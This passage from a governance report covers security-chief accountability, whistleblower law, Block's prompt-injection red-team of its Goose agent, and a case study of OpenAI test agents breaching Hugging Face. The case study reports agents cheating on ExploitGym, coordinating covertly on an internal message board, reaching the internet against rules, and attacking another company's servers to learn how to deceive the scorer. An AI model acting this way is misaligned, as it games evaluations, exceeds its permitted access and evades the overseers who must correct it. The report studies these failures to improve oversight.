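| Compliance staff (second line) | Customer data that reaches the wrong person | Head of support and security chief | A use that breaks the law |
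| Internal audit (third line) | Warnings that nobody answered, and a pause that doesn't work | Board | Only its own assurance |
| Board | Risks beyond the appetite it set | Shareholders, and regulators where the law requires | Any agent |

Under this arrangement, the security chief would respond to the tester's report by pausing the agent on Tuesday. The head of support would propose removing its access to addresses, and the chief executive would decide by Friday if the two disagreed. Audit would later check that all this happened.

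The model gives the second line no veto, so it is not the source of the security chief's power to pause the agent. A firm could therefore follow the model, or the six-agency guidance, and still have several people watching an agent that only the head of support and her superiors could stop. However, the IIA does let the heads of second-line functions report directly to the board, and notes that the law requires this at some regulated financial institutions.

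With the pause added, each party answers for something it controls. The head of support answers for the decision to keep the agent running. The security chief answers for getting the warning to her and, if necessary, to her superiors. The board answers for whether the arrangement works. This seems better than giving any one of them the whole duty, because the security chief doesn't have to answer for a business decision and the head of support doesn't have to report on herself.

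Turner observes that people often blame the three lines model for failures in scandals, though few alternatives exist. The model can fail when the checks depend on one another. If each of the three lines has a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw and they check independently, all three will miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. If the security team and the auditors both rely on the head of support's reports, the figure could be close to 30 per cent.

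IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) encourages auditors and the other lines to coordinate their work, and says independence does not mean complete isolation. It cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which only 9 per cent of nearly 2,000 professionals said their organisation had a mature effort of this kind. Coordination avoids duplicated work and can reveal areas that nobody is checking. For the support agent, though, the auditors should send some hostile tickets themselves and not just read the security team's results.

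### Tracing two claims about who is in charge

People arguing about who runs AI security often cite two statistics, that 96 per cent of security chiefs are responsible for AI governance and that security chiefs rank only fourth in deciding about AI security. The original surveys don't show that firms make security chiefs take the blame while other executives hold the power, although the two figures together suggest it.

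The 96 per cent figure comes from Splunk, for which Oxford Economics surveyed 650 security chiefs in nine countries. AI governance was one of several duties the chiefs reported having, and 85 per cent were also responsible for secure software development. Splunk's *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era* explains that AI governance involves shaping policy, vetting models and ensuring secure adoption. A security chief could do all three and still be overruled by the head of support.

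The fourth place comes from a survey that the security company Acuvity announced through Business Wire in October 2025. The survey now appears under Proofpoint's name as *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025). About 275 American leaders in security, IT, risk and compliance chose one answer to the question "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" The last column of the table shows the shares as approximate numbers of people.

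| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information officer or IT organisation | 29% | 80 |
| Chief data officer | 17.4% | 48 |
| Infrastructure or operations team | 15% | 41 |
| Security chief or security organisation | 14.5% | 40 |
| Chief technology officer or engineering | 12.3% | 34 |
| Shared responsibility | 10.1% | 28 |

Third and fourth place are about one respondent apart, and second and fourth about eight. Only the IT chief's lead is too large to be easily explained by chance. The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders* attributes that lead to IT chiefs typically overseeing the first adoption of a technology. Some respondents may also have chosen "IT organisation" because their security team is part of it.

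More importantly, Proofpoint writes that IT chiefs "control" 29 per cent of AI security decisions, but its question was about responsibility and didn't ask who decides. The two results are compatible, because nearly all security chiefs can have some responsibility for AI while few have primary responsibility. Neither survey measured who can overrule whom, and both date from summer 2025, before many firms used agents widely.

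Evidence from 2026 suggests that the sides are in dispute more than that one is clearly losing. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 73 per cent reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. "Conflict" could mean anything from a serious dispute to a minor disagreement. In Okta's survey, 31 per cent of security executives felt fully aligned with their senior executives and board on acceptable AI risk. The US figure was 12 per cent, but that is only about five of 43 people.

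Some firms may have no security chief to take on the duty. In Deloitte's survey of organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 49 per cent reported having the role in 2026, up from 31 per cent in 2023. Many of the others presumably have someone who does the job under a lesser title, and that person would find it even harder to stop a popular agent.

### Whom the security chief reports to

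If the security chief reports to the IT chief, a warning about an agent platform goes first to the person who probably chose the platform. That person can soften the warning or leave it out when reporting to the chief executive. A study by IANS and Artico Search, covered in 1001rss' *More CISOs represented at executive level*, found that 36 per cent of security chiefs report to a business leader such as the chief executive, general counsel or chief risk officer. Most of the rest presumably report to a technology executive. The study also found that the share of large enterprises with a security chief at executive level rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2025.

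The IT department makes many of the fixes a security chief asks for, and it may cooperate less with her if she works outside IT. A firm could leave her in IT for daily work but let her take an unresolved warning directly to the chief executive or a board committee. The IIA already recommends something similar for the head of internal audit, who should be able to meet the board without management present.

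Access to an organisation's leaders helps only if they want the truth to come out. When hackers stole data from Uber in 2016, the security chief, Joe Sullivan, told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, within about a day, but Uber kept the breach secret for a year.

### What happened to Joe Sullivan and Timothy Brown

The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber when the hackers contacted the company in November 2016. They had copied data on about 57 million users and drivers. Sullivan's team paid them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had the hackers sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Nobody told the commission until November 2017, when Uber's new management disclosed the breach and dismissed Sullivan.

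In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. The jury convicted Sullivan for hiding a breach, but many security chiefs took the case as a sign that they could go to prison for the breach itself.

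The SolarWinds case is more troubling for people who write warnings. Hackers working for Russian intelligence planted malicious code in an update to the company's network software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it before the attack became public in December 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about its security. As evidence, the SEC quoted Brown's own 2018 internal presentation, which said the company's critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state".

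A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let the SEC pursue those about a security statement on the company's website. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case. Brown paid no penalty, but he had spent two years as a defendant. The SEC's complaint concerned what the company told the public. An honest internal warning was not itself an offence, but Brown's helped the SEC argue that he knew the public statements were wrong.

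Shareholders sued SolarWinds' directors for poor oversight, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack became public. A Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022 because poor oversight falls short of the bad faith that the law requires. At least in this case, the person who wrote the warning faced more legal pressure than the directors who should have asked for it.

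### Whether liability produces warnings or paperwork

In Splunk's survey, 78 per cent of security chiefs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. Splunk collected the answers in July and August 2025, after Sullivan had lost his appeal and before the SEC dropped its case against Brown, so the worry may since have eased. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* says personal exposure affects how security leaders approach risk, documentation and communication with the board. It is less clear whether they now give more honest warnings or are only more careful about how they give them.

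In HiddenLayer's survey, 53 per cent of respondents admitted withholding a breach report for fear of backlash, although 85 per cent supported mandatory disclosure. But "backlash" may include anger from customers or a boss as well as prosecution, and the result concerns breaches that had already happened. No study seems to have compared the warnings given by security chiefs who face more legal risk with those given by chiefs who face less.

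The effect probably depends on what the law punishes. A penalty for concealment, as in Sullivan's case, makes silence riskier, so it should encourage people to report. But because a security chief can't fully prevent breaches, a penalty for the breach itself would encourage her to warn about everything, to be able to prove it later. That would add to the many warnings that managers already ignore.

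A third possibility, used in British banking regulation, is to punish a named executive for failing to take reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former IT chief, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that a supplier was ready for the move. Under this kind of rule, the retailer's head of support could keep an agent running and not be punished if it later leaked data, provided she had investigated the tester's report and acted sensibly on it. The rule would also put liability on the person with the power to decide. But "reasonable" is vague, so cautious executives may still collect paperwork to prove they met the standard.

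Readers can often tell a useful memo from a defensive one by whether its author asks for anything. "The agent programme carries elevated risk, and we recommend continued monitoring" protects its author and requires nothing of anyone. "A stranger can get a customer's address by sending one ticket, so please remove the agent's access to addresses by Friday or sign to accept the risk" requires the head of support to decide. A company lawyer might prefer the first memo, because the second would look much worse in court if the firm ignored it. To encourage the second kind, a firm could promise in advance to pay the legal costs of a security chief who reports honestly, and have internal audit check that each such memo received an answer.

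## Warnings from staff, red teams and outside researchers

The executives who might be responsible for a warning rarely discover the problem themselves. At the retailer, a tester found that the agent would reveal a stranger's address, and a customer or support worker could have found it earlier. This is the main argument for the view that early warnings cannot depend on any executive and must come from people who work close to the system or are independent of the firm. The view concerns only where warnings start, because someone with authority must still stop the agent.

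People who work closely with an agent see a lot of what it does, but they could lose their jobs for raising the alarm. Outsiders risk less by speaking up, but they see less of the agent, and the firm often decides how much they see.

### Customers, support staff and engineers

Ordinary users see how an agent behaves in situations that nobody thought to test, though each of them sees very little. Suppose the retailer's agent answers 1,000 tickets a day and puts another customer's address in one reply out of 5,000, or about one every five days. If one in ten recipients complains, and one in four complaints reaches someone who realises that the agent is leaking data, the firm will take about 200 days on average to find out. By then the agent will have exposed about 40 addresses. If every complaint went straight to the security team, the average wait would fall to 50 days.

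A note on the website of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, calls user complaints and bug reports "incident analogues". Many companies collect these without calling them incidents, and the note suggests that product liability may make them warier of collecting reports under that name. The label affects who reads the complaint. If a complaint about an address in an agent's reply is filed as "wrong answer", it goes to the people who improve the agent's answers, and they may correct the reply without asking how the agent got the address.

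Customers lose nothing by complaining, but they seldom know what they have found. Support staff know the rules well enough to spot an odd reply, but like any subordinates, they have reasons to keep quiet. Engineers can warn earliest, because the danger is visible in the permission settings before the agent starts answering tickets. But the engineer who notices may have chosen those settings, and probably works for someone who wants the agent running soon. After the outage involving Kiro, AWS employees told a newspaper that it had been foreseeable.

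### Block's attack on its own agent

Unlike most staff, a red team is paid to report bad news. The payments company Block developed Goose, an open-source agent that writes code and automates other work, and many of its employees use it. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes an exercise in which the company's testers tried to break into employees' computers through Goose. They eventually compromised one laptop by using prompt injection and tricking the laptop's user. Block's detection team noticed the simulated attack and contained it.

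Block then made several changes. Invitations from unknown outsiders no longer appear on an employee's main calendar until the employee acknowledges them. Goose now displays a shared workflow's instructions when a user loads it, and removes hidden characters from them. Its developers also added a first version of a prompt injection detector. The security team became better able to link an agent's behaviour to events on the computer running it, and added AI-specific steps to its response procedures. None of these changes altered the language model, and the calendar rule would be sensible even in a firm without agents.

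Two earlier attempts had failed, partly because newer models were harder to mislead, but also because the testers reached a limit on how many invitations they could send, an update happened to disrupt the attack, and they made a typing error. A real attacker could have waited or corrected the typo. If Block had ended the exercise after the first unsuccessful week, its report would have been reassuring even though the agent was still open to attack.

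This account comes from Block itself, and a company is more likely to publish an exercise that ended well. A red team's employer also decides which systems the team may attack and what happens to the results. Block's testers could take their findings to the people who write Goose. The retailer bought its agent, so its testers could get the agent's access narrowed but would have to ask the supplier to change the product.

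Executives have to weigh even a clear finding against other concerns. Conffab's *Block red-teamed its own AI agent to run an infostealer* (2026) quotes Block's security chief, Nettesheim, asking which was the bigger risk: "Not taking advantage of the technology enough? Or the security downsides of it?" The question is reasonable, and the exercise gave Nettesheim better evidence about the security downsides. Most security chiefs have less evidence, since few of those in the IANS survey used red teams for AI.

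### Outside security researchers

Independent researchers study a product as the supplier sells it, so one report can protect thousands of firms. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the researchers published it, so customers didn't have to do anything. But outsiders usually can't see what permissions a particular firm has granted its agents, and much of the danger comes from those permissions.

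Researchers who find a weakness normally tell the supplier privately and agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days later, which gives the supplier a reason to hurry. This works poorly for prompt injection, because a supplier may be able to block one attack by the deadline but can't remove the weakness behind it. Publication may therefore help attackers find variants. Keeping the weakness secret also leaves customers exposed, because those who don't know about it have no reason to restrict their agents.

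Anyone who tests a system without permission risks a lawsuit or prosecution. The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop companies from suing. Researchers face less legal risk if they buy the supplier's agent and attack their own copy than if they send hostile tickets to the retailer.

Outside researchers need someone to write to. Large suppliers have an address for security reports, and some pay for them. A retailer may have only a customer service form, and a warning about its support agent would then go first to that agent.

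Outside researchers have a motive to look for dramatic discoveries, which bring publicity and sometimes customers. But the supplier can repeat a demonstration, which makes it easier to check than a survey.

### What staff at AI companies have said

Employees of the companies that build the models can see problems before customers do, because they work with models that nobody outside can use. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them, at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers were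 asking for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Signing was therefore not a revolt and put few careers at risk. The letter is good evidence that concern reaches the top of these companies, but not much evidence of whether their staff can safely contradict management.

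The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects criticisms of the letter, including that it is naive about China, that it seeks rules that suit the existing companies, and that it is odd to ask Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. The signers could answer the last criticism by saying that a company that stops alone loses business to its rivals. But companies sometimes slow down alone. Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI was delaying its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had just said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

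Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". People give up far more by resigning than by signing a statement, so a resignation is better evidence of sincerity. But a person can resign only once, and afterwards no longer sees what the company is building.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Her sources said these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

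OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, which is a lot for a news story but a small part of two large workforces, so "many employees" could be a tenth of the staff or most of them. Readers also can't examine the tests, and a firm that buys agents can't tell from the story which product to restrict. In its reply, however, Anthropic in effect concedes that a company running a powerful model only on its own systems is itself deploying an agent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Staff who worry about such models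 are in much the same position as the retailer's engineer, but with far more at stake.

### Which employees the law protects

Several recent laws protect people who warn about AI or require companies to report incidents. They mainly cover companies that develop the largest models, as measured by the number of computing operations used in training.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
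|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations (presumed to pose systemic risk) |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Staff protected | Those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | No separate protection; general labour law applies | People who learn of breaches of the Act through their work |
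| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Incident reports August 2025, staff protection August 2026 |

In California, a covered employee may report concerns to a superior, a colleague with power to investigate, a federal authority or the state's attorney general. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a *catastrophic risk*. The act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

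SB 53 would probably protect a safety researcher who warns that a new model can't be contained. It might not protect an engineer who noticed the same problem while making the model faster, because assessing such risks isn't her job. Neither would be protected for talking to Axios, because journalists are not among the recipients listed in the law.

SB 53 would not cover a support worker or security analyst at an ordinary California shop who told a manager that the shop's AI agent reveals customers' addresses. The shop only uses a model, neither employee's job includes assessing catastrophic risks, and a leak of addresses is far below the threshold for such a risk.

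Older laws may help them both. California's labour code protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a breach of the law, and state law requires businesses to take reasonable care of personal information. New York's labour law gives similar protection. How she words the warning could therefore matter. "The agent sends people's addresses to strangers, and I think that breaks privacy law" is much closer to what these laws protect than "the agent has too much access", which is an opinion about engineering.

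In the EU she would have a clearer case. The general whistleblower directive explicitly covers breaches of data protection and network security rules. It also requires firms with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel and to give feedback within about three months. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and shows a failure to meet a legal obligation, which would include the duty to keep personal data secure. An employee worried about a badly secured agent gets most of her protection from laws that are not specific to AI.

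Incident reporting duties can miss weaknesses that have not yet caused harm. Under EU data protection law, a firm normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak of personal data, but it does not have to report a weakness that has not yet leaked anything. Most of the incidents that California's act covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm.

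That broader kind of reporting would be more useful as a warning. If firms had to share near misses with one another, PocketOS would not have had to rely on news stories about Jason Lemkin's database. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national database through which companies could learn from one another's incidents. But a firm that reports a near miss creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. Pilots who report their own mistakes get limited immunity, which eases this problem in aviation, and an AI database would probably need something similar.

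### METR's case for independent investigations

After a serious incident, the company that ran the agent usually decides what to examine and what to publish. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune credits OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing their failures but argues that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system". METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR does not regard the Hugging Face incident as isolated, because its earlier report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

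Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. Then they would look for the cause in training and judge whether the company's planned fix would address it. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In some cases they might ask the company to retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

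The usual alternative, a test of the finished model shortly before release, comes too late for some of these problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But there is some direct evidence that outsiders find problems. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. A researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined the second. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

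METR's president, Chris Painter, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

The simplest objection to investigations is their cost. A full one could take weeks or months, although METR suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Three investigators working for six weeks at £1,500 a day each would cost £135,000. That would be far too much to spend on a mistaken refund, but if a flaw in a supplier's agent would cost each of 1,000 customers £2,000, finding it would be worth £2 million. No single customer would pay £135,000 to avoid a £2,000 loss, and the supplier would have little reason to pay if its customers bore the losses. Donors can cover part of the gap. METR raised commitments of about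 $71 million in six months of 2026, but this money also has to fund its other work.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company prefers to show it to evaluators who then publish their conclusions. Sharing the information with more people also gives attackers more targets. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

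Showing evidence only to evaluators would work better if everyone agreed on how to judge it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against a standard. If the evidence is also secret, outsiders cannot tell good judgement from bad. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity, but she has experience of such work as one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

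The most serious objection is that investigators depend on the company for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. They also based it solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any of their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence a review, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

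Access has improved since then. In October Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them now work in its offices on company equipment, although Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. That is a good standard, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its job is not wholly independent of that company.

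OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Under one of the agreements, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, assessors can spend six weeks on site examining the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

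Legal powers to compel cooperation would reduce this dependence. Common Dreams reports a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for a federal body, modelled on the US agency that investigates air crashes, that could demand documents and testimony after a serious AI incident. It would investigate only after clear triggers, and the law could protect some confidential information. A bipartisan bill described by Rep. Ted Lieu's office would require government-accredited auditors to audit the security of the most powerful models. Illinois has already enacted an audit law. From January 2028, companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance audit is narrower than what METR wants, because a company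 can follow its own safety policy and still not know why its agent misbehaved.

None of these schemes would send anyone to look at the retailer's support agent, so the retailer would have to arrange that itself. Ideally, before signing the contract, it would require the supplier to keep full logs and to let a tester of the retailer's choice examine the agent after an incident. One shop may lack the bargaining power to insist on this. A trade association or an insurer acting for several hundred shops would have a better chance, and could share the tester's findings with all of them.

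## How OpenAI handled early warnings before its agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. OpenAI has since published a good deal about who noticed what, so the case shows unusually clearly how a warning can reach people without stopping the work. The main sources are two documents OpenAI released on 26 August, a technical report and a shorter account titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

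The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sealed environments to contain them. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The agents kept trying. Although they should have been working alone, they left one another notes on an internal software service, which became a message board for sharing ways to cheat and to reach the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part.

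Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What staff knew and what they decided

The top row of the table comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The other rows come from OpenAI's own accounts.

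| Date | Who knew what | Who could have stopped the work | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees told top executives that monitoring of tests was inadequate | The executives | Continue, to release models on time |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Unclear | No recorded decision to stop |
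| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents in an evaluation, who were using the message board to move through the network | Unclear; on-call staff gave advice | Let the evaluation run |
| 5 July | Responders found a serious compromise of the software service, but their leaders did not know about the message board | Probably the leaders of the response | Take the service offline and rebuild it |
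| 7 July | The same people knew the same things | Whoever approved the restart | Resume evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI knew of the breach | Nobody, without that knowledge | None |
| 19–20 July | Responders investigated a new alert and connected it to Hugging Face | The responders | Stop the evaluation and tell Hugging Face |

The New York Times saw the employees' messages, so there is little doubt that they gave the warning. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, adds that, according to staff, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made most of the daily security decisions. That doesn't show that either of them received the emails. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI takes all such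 concerns seriously and has channels for raising them.

One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet, although The Next Web, in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the company knew. OpenAI has not said whether that team told anyone else or had the right to stop a run.

By 27 June, incident responders had a fairly accurate picture of what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI, on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". That wording doesn't specify who received the advice or who would have made the decision if the advice had been different.

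OpenAI responded much more vigorously on 5 July. The agents had used the software service so heavily that it failed, and responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They removed the exposed credentials, closed the route they had found, and had a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had regained internet access and built a new message board.

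Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a breach. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. By the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. An alert on 19 July about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led to that discovery. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compared their findings.

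### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

Missing monitoring best explains why OpenAI did not notice the breach itself during the week it happened. OpenAI had software that reads a model's *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes before acting, and flags signs of misconduct. It ran this software on most of its internal coding agents but not on these evaluations. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) emphasises this failure, noting that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

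OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But people had noticed the problem earlier without that software, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Monitors might have given an even earlier warning if OpenAI had also run them on the training runs in May, but the staff who did notice something in May had no clear effect on what happened next. The two employees had complained about this gap in monitoring, so the gap was partly the result of an earlier warning that failed.

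Unclear ownership better explains the decisions of early July. Security staff look for intruders, flaws and stolen credentials, while alignment staff study why a model does things its developers did not intend. An agent that breaks into the software of the company running it is a problem for both. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

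The same narrow view could explain the restart. The security team's repair wiped the message board, but OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the board. Rebuilding a server could not remove a habit the model had learned. Someone from the alignment side might have asked why agents on separate tasks were cooperating, and whether they would do it again. That person might not have delayed the restart, but it is hard to see who else would have asked.

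OpenAI also lacked a clear rule for reporting such findings to its leaders. The team that saw the messages in May needed to know that it should report unauthorised communication between agents, and to whom. Such a rule might have brought the May observation and the June alert to the attention of the leaders who handled the July compromise. It would not have helped the two employees, who took their concerns directly to the top leaders. Those leaders decided to carry on, by the employees' account because of the release schedule.

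The most sympathetic explanation is that the warnings looked weaker at the time than they do in hindsight. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so signs of an attack are less surprising there than in a payroll system. Agents also often cheat on tests, and OpenAI calls fighting this "a constant effort". Staff may have come to see such behaviour as routine, a pattern known as the normalisation of deviance, or they may have judged each case on its merits. We can't tell whether they were careless without knowing how many similar alerts had led to nothing, and OpenAI's report doesn't include that number.

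This defence is reasonable for late May, and perhaps for 27 June, but weak for 5 July, when the agents had taken control of a service that many research workloads shared. OpenAI judges its response differently in its two accounts. In the technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, it says they "should have" and adds that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, saying that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

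Poor ownership and escalation seem to explain more than missing monitoring does, because they explain the period when stopping would have been easiest. The New York Times' account suggests that pressure to release models also mattered, but nobody has shown that it influenced the decisions of 27 June or 7 July.

### What METR and Redwood could check

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a six-day investigation of part of the incident, carried out at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Forlini, the agents sent some 70,000 messages.

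Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, explains that the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, but then worried that the automatic scorer would detect it. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive or tamper with it. This was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for that kind of cheating.

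These findings support the monitoring explanation for the second week of July. More than 50 agents had posted within a few hours of the new board's first message, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some wrote that the activity was unethical and that they would not take part. A person or program reading those posts would have had a good chance of noticing that something was badly wrong.

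The investigation can't establish why the earlier warnings failed. Nearly all its data covered 7 to 13 July, after OpenAI had decided to restart the tests. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the work to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so the investigators did not assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned reforms. They also had no chance to check OpenAI's technical report before publication. METR and Redwood took no payment, and Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no redactions that were important to the investigators' conclusions, apart from those noted in the text. But the public account of who knew what in May, June and early July comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which is one reason people have called for independent investigations with wider powers.

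### OpenAI's new rules on stopping a test

OpenAI has promised a list of *severity triggers*, kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples include agents trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with each other without authorisation, and getting past another company's security controls. The behaviour staff saw in late May and on 27 June would match at least one of these. But the list is clearly modelled on the last incident, and OpenAI expects that future incidents may look different.

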